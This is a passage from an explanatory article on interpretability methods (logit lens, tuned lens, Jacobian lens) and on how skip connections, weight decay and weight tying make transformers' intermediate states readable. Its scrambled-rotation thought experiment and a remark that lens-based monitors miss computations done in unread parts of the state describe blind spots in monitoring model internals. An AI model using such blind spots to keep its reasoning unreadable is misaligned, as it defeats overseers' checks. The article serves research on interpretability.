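# Do architecture and regularization choices make a neural network's intermediate computation legible?

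## What intermediate states are and why anyone can read them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The steps depend on adjustable numbers called weights, which training sets by trial and correction, so nobody writes down what a given weight is for. Interpretability researchers try to work this out afterwards by examining the numbers inside the trained network. A deep network arranges the steps in many layers. Researchers can often take the list of numbers a language model has computed halfway through its layers and get a sensible guess at the next word from it. This is surprising because training usually checks only the final answer and doesn't require the layers in between to hold anything a person could recognize.

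A common explanation for why intermediate states are legible is that networks use skip connections and weight decay, which designers usually choose for other reasons. Skip connections are part of the architecture and add each layer's input to its output. Weight decay is a form of regularization (a rule that restrains the weights during training) that shrinks every weight slightly at every step. If this explanation is right, designers who drop these choices for speed or accuracy could lose legibility without noticing.

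### From a token to a prediction

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. The model looks up each token's row in a table called the embedding matrix. In the largest version of GPT-2, each row holds 1,600 numbers. The row, plus information about the token's position in the text, is the starting state x₀.

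The state then goes through 48 blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from the states at earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. The MLP multiplies the state by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to 1,600 numbers. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the network's neurons.

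Neither part replaces the state. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out the two additions separately: the attention output goes onto the old state, and the MLP reads that sum and adds its own output. Taking the block as a whole, with f for everything it adds, the rule is

xₖ = xₖ₋₁ + fₖ(xₖ₋₁)

and after n blocks the final state is the starting state plus everything the blocks have added along the way. Each xₖ is an intermediate state. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own. Blocks read from it and add to it, and what one block has written stays there unless a later block writes something that cancels it.

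A running sum can grow, so modern transformers normalize the state before each part of a block reads it. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, subtracts the mean of the 1,600 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset to each coordinate. Ferrando and colleagues describe the subtraction as projecting the state onto a flat surface and the division as moving it onto a sphere of fixed radius. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which leaves out the subtraction. In both cases the block receives the direction of the state but not its length. Normalization doesn't change the running sum itself, because only the copy sent to the block is normalized.

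After the last block, the model normalizes the state once more and applies the unembedding, a matrix W_U with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. It computes each token's score, or logit, by multiplying the state by that token's vector, coordinate by coordinate, and summing the results. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, but many other models learn separate ones.

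### The logit lens

The state has 1,600 numbers after block 12, just as it has after block 48, so nothing in the arithmetic prevents anyone from applying the last step early. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, did this with GPT-2 and named the method the logit lens. In symbols,

logit lens(xₖ) = Norm(xₖ) W_U

with no fitting and no extra training. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the formula by writing the final state as xₖ plus all later additions and then setting those additions to zero. The lens therefore gives the prediction the model would make if every remaining block added nothing. Since the unembedding is linear, the final scores are a sum of contributions from the starting state and from each block, and (apart from the rescaling in the normalization) the lens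 reads the part of that sum which has accumulated so far.

nostalgebraist ran GPT-2 on the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3 and printed the top guess at every second layer. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. After that came shallow guesses, words of the right part of speech or register, and then better ones. Where the text read "model with 175", the early guess was "million" and the model later settled on a comma (the true next word was "billion"). After "an aut" it first produced "oreceptor" and only later the correct "oregressive". In most cases the model's eventual top choice already ranked high among the 50,257 candidates by the middle layers, and the later layers mostly reordered the leading ones. The whole distribution also moved toward the final one fairly steadily, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

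One exception was a passage that began "when people say plasma" and later repeated "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word appeared in the readout only in the very last layers. Earlier layers must have carried usable information about the word in a form the lens did not show. *PatchLens* (2026), an account of interpretability methods for non-experts, cautions that the lens shows information present in a state, which may differ from what the model will output and from what it uses internally. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may drop in rank later, and information that later layers depend on may never appear as a top token.

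A commenter on the 2020 post later pointed to a paper that had applied essentially the same technique to BERT, an earlier Google language model, some months before the post. Belrose and colleagues found models on which the plain lens recovers little, and researchers have since built corrected versions. These include the tuned lens, which adds a trained adjustment for each layer, and the Jacobian lens, which uses the average effect a state has on later states in the model. Still, it is surprising that an uncorrected readout worked on GPT-2 at all, and this needs an explanation.

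### Why this needs explaining

As a small example, suppose a model without normalization has a vocabulary of three words and states of two numbers. Its unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (−1, 0) for "car". We rotate the state (2, 0) by 90 degrees to get (0, 2), then read both states.

| State | Unembedding | Scores (cat, dog, car) | Probabilities (cat, dog, car) |
|---|---|---|---|
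| (2, 0) | original | 2, 0, −2 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |
| (0, 2) | original | 0, 2, 0 | 0.11, 0.79, 0.11 |
| (0, 2) | turned by the same 90 degrees | 2, 0, −2 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |

The rotated state holds exactly the same information, since reversing the rotation recovers the original. Even so, the original unembedding decodes it as "dog" with some confidence.

A network could rotate its own intermediate states at every layer. Each layer would undo the previous layer's rotation, do its ordinary work, and then apply a new rotation, except that the last layer would leave its result unrotated. The outputs would match the original network's for every input, but the logit lens would produce nonsense at every layer but the last. Training scores only the outputs, so it does not directly favor the readable network over the scrambled one. nostalgebraist raised this possibility to ask why GPT-2 had not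 ended up scrambled.

Whether a rotation affects the logit lens depends on whether it is the same at every layer. In *SliceGPT*, a method for shrinking language models, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove that one can rotate a transformer's whole residual stream without changing its outputs. To do this, one rotates the embedding and everything the blocks write, and applies the opposite rotation wherever a block or the unembedding reads. This works with RMSNorm because a rotation preserves a vector's length. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which singles out one direction, so they first fold that subtraction into the neighboring weights. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimizers, states that the embeddings, all layers and the output head must share one rotation. The logit lens still works under a shared rotation because the unembedding rotates with the states, as in the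 last row of the table.

Rotations that differ from layer to layer do not work with an ordinary skip connection. It carries the old state forward unrotated, while the block's output arrives in the new coordinates, so the two cannot be meaningfully added. To allow a separate rotation at each block, Ashkboos and colleagues had to put an extra matrix on the skip connection. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise classes that matrix as a new operation. The matrix cannot be absorbed into the existing weights, so the scrambled twin of GPT-2 is not a standard transformer with different weights.

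A standard block could still imitate the turn by adding a correction. In the example it would have to add (−2, 2) to (2, 0), and that correction has length 2.83, which is longer than the state itself. Normalization also removes the length of the block's input and leaves only the direction, so the block adds the same correction to (2, 0) and (4, 0), even though they need corrections of different sizes. The block can therefore approximate the turn where the lengths are predictable, but it cannot turn every state exactly.

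### The two-part explanation

nostalgebraist's answer had two parts. Every connection in a transformer has the form x + f(x), so a block that adds nothing passes its input through intact, and the state tends to stay in the same coordinates unless training finds some reason to change them. Weight decay, for its part, favors small weights, and a network can keep its weights small by dividing a large change among many layers, since several small numbers have a smaller sum of squares than one large number with the same total. Hence a state that changes a little at a time, in coordinates which the unembedding can read throughout.

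Neither small steps nor skip connections are enough alone to explain why intermediate states are readable. A 90-degree turn spread over 48 blocks comes to less than 2 degrees per block, and each such step changes the state by only about 3 percent of its length, yet a state from the start of the network would be unreadable to the unembedding at the end. A network with skip connections can still have a few blocks that overwrite nearly everything. The explanation is more convincing when the two are combined. With a skip connection, a block needs no weights to leave the coordinates alone, whereas turning them takes weights, which weight decay penalizes, and brings no benefit.

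Shared coordinates let the unembedding read a middle state, but they do not guarantee that the blocks write anything there that it can read. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly interact with a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for blocks to pass information to one another. If the toy states had a third number, which all three words multiply by zero, a block could store any value there without changing the readout. The state (0, 0, 2) would read as one third cat, one third dog and one third car. GPT-2's late retrieval of "plasma" may be a similar case. Much of the intermediate content still shows up as plausible next words, probably more because of how blocks divide up the task than because of the coordinates.

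Ashkboos and colleagues originally planned to use a single rotation for the whole model, aligned with the directions along which its states vary most, but gave this up when they saw that those directions differed between blocks. This is compatible with shared coordinates, since blocks can add new material along new directions without moving what is already there. So sharing coordinates does not mean that all the layers look alike.

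*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides more recent evidence for the shared coordinates. As one test of their account, Shone and Dunlap moved the outputs of individual neurons to other layers and found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This supports the description in the two-part answer, but it is weak evidence about the cause because the experiment had no comparison model without skip connections or without weight decay.

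nostalgebraist offered all this as an informal argument, without an experiment, and was not fully satisfied with it. The story would make the readouts unsurprising, except that the input word largely vanishes from them after the very first layer, where gradual change would lead one to expect a slow fade.

### Three senses of "legible"

People who call a network legible may mean one of three things. The first is that its states decode into meaningful content, as when someone uses the logit lens to extract a word, a fact or a guess from the whole vector at some layer. The second is that a short description of a unit, usually a neuron, tells when it will be active or what it does. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue for this kind of legibility in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, where they call neurons concisely describable and predictable. The third concerns circuits, the sets of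 units and connections that together produce some behavior, and means that they are small enough for a person to follow from beginning to end.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. The most famous example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition is a hypothesis about why this happens. As *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes it, a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes little interference as long as few features are active at once. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating the two words as synonyms, since polysemanticity is something people observe in neurons and superposition is one possible explanation of it. *Neural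 Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong diagnosis for the image model that had convinced much of the field.

A model can have one of these kinds of legibility without the others. The logit lens first succeeded on GPT-2, but when researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations for GPT-2's roughly 307,000 neurons, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of them, under 2 percent. Some of that failure may be due to the explanations rather than the neurons, as the newer work from Goodfire suggests. A model whose units can be described may also still lack small circuits. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. From the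 smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but their number rose about twentyfold. Even if every one of those neurons had a clear description, a full account of one prediction would be very long.

The two-part explanation covers only the decoding of states. Rotating the entire residual stream of a readable transformer by the recipe in *SliceGPT* doesn't change the words the logit lens returns. It doesn't change any neuron's activity either, because the matrix that feeds each neuron now undoes the rotation. Only the individual coordinates of the stream change, and they now mix together what used to lie on separate axes. So even if skip connections keep one set of coordinates through all the layers, as they are supposed to, any single axis may not mean anything. Neurons differ because the nonlinear function acts on them one at a time,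 so rotating them would change what the network computes. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis, and they add that having one does not guarantee that features line up with it. Whether neurons make sense, and whether circuits are small, will depend on other facts about the architecture and the training.

### What would count as evidence

Most of the evidence for the two-part explanation is that networks with skip connections, trained with weight decay, turn out to have readable states. This is weak evidence. Nearly all transformers have skip connections, so finding legible ones doesn't let us separate the effect of skip connections from the effects of the training data, the next-word objective, or anything else language models share.

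Intervening on a trained network can show that a readout reflects something the model uses, but not why training produced a model with that property. Belrose and colleagues argue that an interpretation should predict what happens when someone alters the network's weights or activations, and they check whether the directions that most influence their lens's output also influence the model's output.

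Answering that requires training two networks with the same size, data and training procedure, one with the feature in question and one without, and measuring legibility in both by the same method. Cammarata reports a comparison that partly meets this standard. In the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, almost no neurons had been interpretable. After ordinary architectural improvements, with model size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100 percent were easy to interpret. Because size and data were held fixed, this is much stronger evidence than another observation of a legible network. But the improvements were made together, so the result can be attributed only to architecture in general, not to any single change. It also concerns describable units, which the two-part explanation doesn't cover.

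Skip connections are harder to test fairly than most features. A deep network without them may train badly, and a network that has learned less could be less legible for that reason alone. Researchers need to match the networks with and without skip connections on performance as well as on size and data, or make a milder change than removing the connections. Weight decay is easier to test because it can be turned off with one setting.

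## How well intermediate states can be read in ordinary language models

The logit lens works less well on some other models than on GPT-2. In 2021 nostalgebraist tried it on GPT-Neo, an open replication of GPT-3, and it failed to extract useful information. Keeping the model's last block in the readout helped only partly. With that change, Belrose and colleagues still got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21 of 32. They also had trouble with BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half the layers of both models, the top guess was often the word the model had just read instead of a plausible next one.

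All of these models have skip connections, so skip connections alone don't guarantee that the unembedding can read the middle of a network.

Even where its guesses look sensible, the logit lens is systematically biased toward some words. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability it gave each word over a large body of text and compared the result with the final layer's average. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two was 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, although the second model is 75 times larger. Part of the change in the readout from one layer to the next may therefore come from this bias shrinking.

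### The tuned lens

The logit lens leaves out whatever the later blocks add, so every readout is off by a constant if those additions don't average to zero. The coordinates may also drift from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues compared the directions along which states vary at each pair of layers in Pythia 12B, and the match got worse as the layers got further apart. This gradual drift became visible only after they removed two coordinates with extreme values, which first appear at layer 4.

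The tuned lens corrects both problems with a matrix Aₖ and a constant vector bₖ for each layer:

tuned lens(xₖ) = Norm(Aₖxₖ + bₖ) W_U

Aₖ starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, so before training the tuned lens behaves like the logit lens. Training adjusts Aₖ and bₖ to minimize the KL divergence between the readout and the model's final distribution, while the model stays frozen. Because the target is the model's prediction rather than the true next word, training doesn't reward the lens for learning patterns in language that the model hasn't learned. The method assumes that, at each layer, the same linear relation connects the state to the final prediction for every input.

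The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens across the models Belrose and colleagues tested, meaning that it gave the true next token a higher probability. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports how often each lens's top guess was the correct next token for a 12-layer model on 204,800 tokens.

| After layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
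| 5 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| 7 | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

From layer 5 on, the tuned lens does about as well as the logit lens does one or two layers later (after layer 5, for example, it matches the logit lens after layer 7, approximately). So in the second half of this model, the logit lens already recovers most of what the tuned lens does. The correction helps far more in GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the tuned lens gave sensible predictions at layers where the logit lens gave none.

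Belrose and colleagues also applied the correction trained for one layer to the states of another, and called the resulting rise in prediction loss the transfer penalty. In Pythia 12B it was low overall, especially between neighboring layers, and it rose as the layers' patterns of variation became less similar (the rank correlation between penalty and similarity was −0.78). A correction trained on a layer with the two extreme coordinates did worse on a layer without them than one trained without them did on a layer with them. This is roughly what one would expect if skip connections keep the coordinates nearly fixed while small changes add up. But distant layers would also differ if the layers between them added information along new directions, and the transfer penalty doesn't distinguish this from a rotation of the coordinates.

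### Does tying the embeddings help?

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which is called weight tying. This could help the logit lens, because each state starts out as the unembedding vector of the token just read, plus position information. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compared each token's embedding and unembedding vectors in several models with separate matrices and found them largely orthogonal, so the blocks in those models have to move the state from one set of directions to another.

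Tying is clearly not enough, though, since GPT-Neo-2.7B also ties its matrices and the logit lens fails on it.

In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) come closest to a controlled comparison. They took two releases of OLMo-1B, one tied and one untied, with the same core architecture but different versions of the training data. They trained tuned lenses on both for the same number of steps and measured how far the readouts were from the final output. At the input layer, the distance was about 9.2 bits for the tied model and 7.0 for the untied one. The difference between the models narrowed with depth.

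Lopardo and colleagues' explanation is that the tied matrix gets much stronger corrections from the output side than from the input side early in training, so it becomes a good unembedding but a poor starting point for the first blocks. After a linear alignment, the tied matrix had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied model's unembedding and 0.53 with that model's embedding. When they strengthened the input side's corrections during training, the bias toward the output side shrank.

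This counts against the idea that tying makes early states easier to read, but tying might still help the plain logit lens. A tuned lens can correct the fixed linear mismatch between embedding and unembedding that might hurt the logit lens in an untied model. Running the plain lens on the same two OLMo models would be an easy first test.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, derive a correction from the model itself instead of fitting one to its predictions. They take the state at some position t after layer k and calculate how the final state, at that position and at every later one, would change if each number in xₖ changed very slightly. These rates of change form a matrix called the Jacobian. It differs from prompt to prompt, so they average it over positions and over a thousand prompts:

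Jₖ = average of ∂x_final(t′) / ∂xₖ(t), over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t

J-lens(xₖ) = Norm(Jₖxₖ) W_U

If Jₖ is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the logit lens.

In the earlier toy model, the unembedding misread the turned "cat" state (0, 2) as "dog". If the later blocks turn the state back on every input, a small increase in its second number always produces an equal increase in the first number of the final state. Jₖ is then exactly the reverse turn, and the J-lens reads "cat". If the later blocks instead used the second number differently on each prompt, averaging would blur or cancel the effects. The J-lens therefore relies on a direction having a fairly consistent effect on later states across prompts.

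Because the average includes later positions, the J-lens returns words the model has become more likely to say at some point, not necessarily next. For example, one question had the answer "red", which the model could reach only by first identifying Mars. The J-lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also returned "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but in lower layers it returned fragments such as "vah".

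Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and numbered its layers from 0 to 100 by depth. The J-lens gives coherent content from about layer 38 to layer 92. In earlier layers, its scores look close to random noise. Within the coherent range, the same concept tends to rank highest across neighboring positions. In the last few layers, the readout switches to the next token.

Others have had similar results on open models. *J-Space*, a July 2026 article on Hugging Face, applied the logit lens and the J-lens to Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "Spider" only after layer 26, whereas the J-lens showed "Spiders" by layer 21 and ranked it first from layers 22 to 24. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, reports reproducing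 several of the paper's findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with only 25 prompts.

Most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from counting effects on later words, rather than from correcting for changes in coordinates. Nanda points out that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position score only slightly better than the logit lens. When the original researchers looked at individual readouts, they did find the restricted version better in earlier layers, an improvement the scores may miss. Still, they describe the plain logit lens as quite useful in practice. At least in the later part of the band, the states seem to be close to the unembedding's coordinates.

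On GPT-2, the J-lens's correction made the readings worse. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post by a self-described beginner, compared how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token. The J-lens ranked it lower at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This is partly the wrong test, since Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worst of the three lenses at matching the model's next-token predictions. But the J-lens also did worse on words up to five positions ahead, where it should have an advantage. Leaving the first 32 positions of each text out of the average Jacobian improved the J-lens's typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, still far behind the logit lens. A few extreme states can evidently distort an average Jacobian, and GPT-2's states needed little correction.

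### Can a fitted lens supply the answer itself?

A lens with millions of fitted parameters might compute the answer itself, because it learns whatever tends to follow from a state, including the results of later computation. For example, if states that hold "spider" usually lead to "eight" a few layers later, a lens trained to match the final output will learn to turn "spider" into "eight", even at a layer where the model has not yet computed "eight". Nanda gives this as the reason to prefer Jacobians, which measure the effect of a change too small to trigger any new processing.

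Belrose and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They searched for the directions whose removal most changed the tuned lens's output, then removed the same directions from the model's states by setting them to their average values. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' influence on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction that mattered to the lens but not to the model. In a second test, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the contents of the ten most influential directions with those from another text. The lens's output and the model's output shifted in similar ways, and the match was somewhat closer than with the logit lens.

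That rules out a lens that relies on information the model ignores, but it doesn't show that the word the lens outputs is already present in the state. Removing "spider" would disrupt both the lens's "eight" and the model's eventual "eight", so the correlation would be high even if the lens had computed "eight" from "spider" before the model did.

Gurnee and colleagues found the tuned lens doing this. On the Mars question, its output was "red" from layer 38 onward. They also assembled six sets of prompts, each requiring a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the question nor the answer. The tuned lens recovered fewer of these concepts than either of the other lenses. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix left the states almost unchanged, and nearly all its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant bₖ, which is the same for every input. Some of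 the improvement that tuned lenses show in early layers may therefore be weak evidence of what the states contain.

The J-lens needs the same scrutiny, because its direction for "spider" might also partly encode "eight". The J-lens gives each word in the vocabulary a vector in the residual stream, and researchers can swap a state's components along two of these vectors without changing the rest of the state. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, but after "spider" is swapped for "ant", it answers 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the answer that matched the new word 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in Haiku 4.5.

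Swapping the intermediates took effect at a depth about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answers directly. If the intermediate swaps worked only because the intermediate's vector contained some of the answer, both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth. Nanda finds this persuasive overall, but reports that on some prompts in Qwen the two swaps worked about equally well. On those prompts, the intermediate swap may have worked only because the vector contained some of the answer.

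### The part of the state that stays unread

The readable content accounts for a small share of the variance in the state. Gurnee and colleagues approximated states in the middle band by adding up J-lens vectors, and after about 25 vectors, adding another helped no more than adding a random direction. These vectors explained at most 10 percent of the variance beyond what random directions explained. *J-Space* cautions that this doesn't mean 10 percent of the dimensions or of the information.

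The readable part is small but has a large effect on some tasks. Without using the lens, the researchers built a vector for each concept by averaging the states that follow the request "Tell me about" that concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. Only 6 to 7 percent of such a vector's variance lay in the readable part. When the model had to think of an item and name it, swapping only that part brought the new item into the top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the rest at the same strength.

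Other tasks hardly depend on the representations the J-lens shows. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text of fixed line width, breaking lines at about the right column, so it must keep some count of characters. But no numbers appeared in the J-lens as it did this, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When breaking lines, the model had used a count in a form the lens did not show.

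In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position across a range of layers. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions stayed about the same. A monitor that reads these states could therefore miss behavior that the model carries out automatically. It could also miss concepts that have no token of their own, since the J-lens has one vector per token and shows "photosynthesis" only as "phot".

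None of the three lenses gives meaningful readouts in the first third of Sonnet 4.5. The early states may hold nothing that words could express, or an average effect across so many later layers may be too crude to reveal what they do hold. In an experiment that didn't depend on the lens, Gurnee and colleagues fed the model varying blends of two country names' embeddings. In early layers the state shifted smoothly with the blend, but from about layer 38 it jumped to one country or the other. The model's response to the blend therefore changes where the readouts begin to make sense, but this doesn't show that the earlier layers hold nothing that words could express.

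## Skip connections and iterative refinement

On models where the logit lens works, its predictions mostly get better from layer to layer. Researchers had noticed something similar in image networks years before nostalgebraist tried the lens on GPT-2. They explained it as iterative refinement, in which successive blocks improve one estimate instead of building new kinds of representation. If they are right, intermediate states are legible because each one is a rough version of the final state.

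The iterative refinement view combines three claims, and a network could satisfy some of them without the others. The first is that layers share coordinates, meaning that a direction in the state has the same meaning at every layer. The second is that loss falls with depth, meaning that the final readout makes smaller errors when applied to deeper states. The third, which is the hardest to satisfy, is that the states converge to a fixed point, so that applying the last block again would change almost nothing.

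An old method for finding the square root of 2 converges by repeatedly replacing a guess g with the average of g and 2/g. Starting from 1, the guesses are 1.5, 1.417 and 1.4142, and after that they hardly change. Training a network to give the right answer after exactly 48 blocks does not require the answer to stay the same after a 49th.

### Estimates instead of levels

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, argued that networks with skip connections don't fit the usual picture of image networks, in which each layer builds a more abstract representation than the one before it, from edges to shapes to objects. They relied largely on other groups' experiments deleting layers from trained networks. In a 15-layer network without skip connections, deleting any layer raised the error on a ten-class task to about 90 percent,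 the rate for random guessing. In networks with skip connections, deleting almost any block raised the error only slightly. Shuffling more of the blocks in a 110-layer network with skip connections raised its error only gradually.

Deleting a layer is a slightly different operation in a network with skip connections than in one without, because the skip connection still carries the old state past the gap. But the next block can evidently use that state, which the skip connection alone doesn't guarantee.

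Residual networks (ResNets), the standard image networks with skip connections, keep the state the same size for a run of blocks, called a stage, and then convert it to a different size. Greff and colleagues proposed that the first block in a stage roughly estimates a set of features, that the later blocks improve the estimate, and that the level of abstraction changes only between stages. For example, of the nine image patches that most activated a certain filter in one network after the first block, six were shiny highlights and three were light sources. Two blocks later, eight of the top nine were highlights.

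To make this precise, they treated the value aₖ of a feature after block k as an estimate of the value A that the feature is approaching. A good early estimate can be noisy but should be right on average:

average of (aₖ − A) = 0

If this holds for two blocks in a row, what the second block adds must also average to zero. Greff and colleagues checked the condition on 5,000 images in a 50-layer ResNet. The average error was close to zero in the first three stages, but the last stage underestimated its features. The spread of the errors shrank from block to block within each stage.

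Comparing averages is a weak test, because a block that replaced every feature with an unrelated one would also pass if the old and new features had the same mean. The shrinking spread is better evidence, but measuring it requires the true A, which nobody knows. If the stage's own final output is used instead, the spread would shrink even for a random walk, since a random walk also gets closer to its own endpoint.

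Greff and colleagues also found a task where ordinary skip connections, which only add to the old state, helped little. In a small language model that built its word representations from characters, they gave a perplexity of 91.3, compared with 92.6 without them. Adding a learned gate that could scale down the old state lowered perplexity to about 79. Greff and colleagues suggested that this model needed to replace parts of its representation depending on the word.

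### Why training might favor steps that lower the loss

*Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) gives a mathematical argument for the refinement view. The argument uses the loss L(x) that results from applying the network's final readout directly to a state x. The gradient ∇L(x) contains the rate at which this loss changes with each number in x, and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

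The last block adds fₙ(xₙ₋₁) to the state, so the final loss is

L(xₙ) = L(xₙ₋₁ + fₙ(xₙ₋₁))

If the addition is small, one can estimate the change in loss by multiplying each added number by its rate of change and summing the results:

L(xₙ) ≈ L(xₙ₋₁) + fₙ(xₙ₋₁) · ∇L(xₙ₋₁)

The same step works for L(xₙ₋₁), then for L(xₙ₋₂), and so on back to any earlier state xₖ:

L(xₙ) ≈ L(xₖ) + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ₋₁) · ∇L(xⱼ₋₁), summed over blocks j = k+1 to n

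Training lowers the left side, and it can do so by making the products on the right negative. A product is negative when the block's output points more than 90 degrees away from the gradient, and so moves the state in a direction that lowers the loss. Training therefore favors blocks that each take something like a gradient descent step on the state instead of the weights.

The estimate leaves out terms that depend on the square and higher powers of the addition. These terms reflect how the gradient changes during the step, and they are negligible only when the step is short. The toy model with the words "cat", "dog" and "car" shows how the step's length affects the estimate. At the state (0, 0), each word has a probability of one third. If the right word is "cat", the loss is 1.10 and the gradient is (−1, 0.33). Both additions below point directly opposite to the gradient, but one is ten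 times as long as the other.

| The block adds | Estimated loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.1) | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| (3, −1) | −2.23 | 0.02 |

The estimate for the long step is impossible, since this loss can't fall below zero.

Skip connections matter to the argument mainly because they make short steps easy. With a skip connection, a block makes a short step whenever its output is small, which weight decay may further encourage. The algebra would also work without skip connections if all the layers had the same width, because any layer's output can be written as its input plus the difference between the two. But that difference would typically be about as large as the state, and the neglected terms would matter a great deal.

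The argument also doesn't establish where in the network the loss falls. Only the sum of the products has to be negative, so a block may increase the loss if others offset the increase. A network whose loss stayed flat for 40 blocks and dropped in the last eight would fit the equation just as well as one that improved steadily. The equation is therefore compatible with models such as GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the logit lens gives no sensible predictions until the late layers.

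### Early blocks build and later blocks refine

Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this on four ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They measured the cosine between each block's output and the gradient of the loss, which is −1 when the output points in the direction that reduces the loss fastest and 0 when it is perpendicular to the gradient. The average cosine was negative for every block, and in the deeper networks it was more negative for later blocks.

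The effect is real but small. For the last block of the 110-layer network, the cosine between the block's output and the gradient was around −0.1, an angle of about 96 degrees. Chance can't explain this, because states in that part of the network have 4,096 numbers, and random directions in that many dimensions have cosines of only about 0.016 in size. But a cosine of −0.1 means that only about 1 percent of the squared length of the block's output lies along the gradient.

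The blocks also differed a lot in how much they changed the state. In the two networks with no trainable layers for converting the state between stages, the first few blocks made large changes, up to twice the length of the state they received, and later blocks made much smaller ones. Deleting the first block ruined these networks' accuracy, but deleting most of the later blocks barely affected it. The other two networks had such layers, and their early blocks stood out much less.

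Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that early blocks build representations and later blocks refine them, unless another layer builds them instead. The first-order argument is sound only for the later blocks, because it requires small steps, and a step twice as long as the state is far too large.

Refinement mostly helped with borderline images. When Jastrzębski and colleagues applied the final classifier after each of the last five blocks, overall accuracy stayed about the same, but a large share of the images that the network had only narrowly misclassified were classified correctly after the next block.

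They then ran the last block of the trained 110-layer network for 20 extra steps. The states exploded in size until the researchers scaled down the block's output, so the block doesn't converge by itself when repeated. With scaling, the loss on training images fell slightly, from 0.0012 to 0.001, but the loss on test images rose. Accuracy on the borderline test images rose from 43 to 53 percent, a gain of about five images out of roughly 51.

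### Ordinary ResNets do not settle

Lippl, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2024) tested convergence more systematically in *Can neural networks benefit from objectives that encourage iterative convergent computations?* They trained six copies of a 101-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and disturbed them in three ways.

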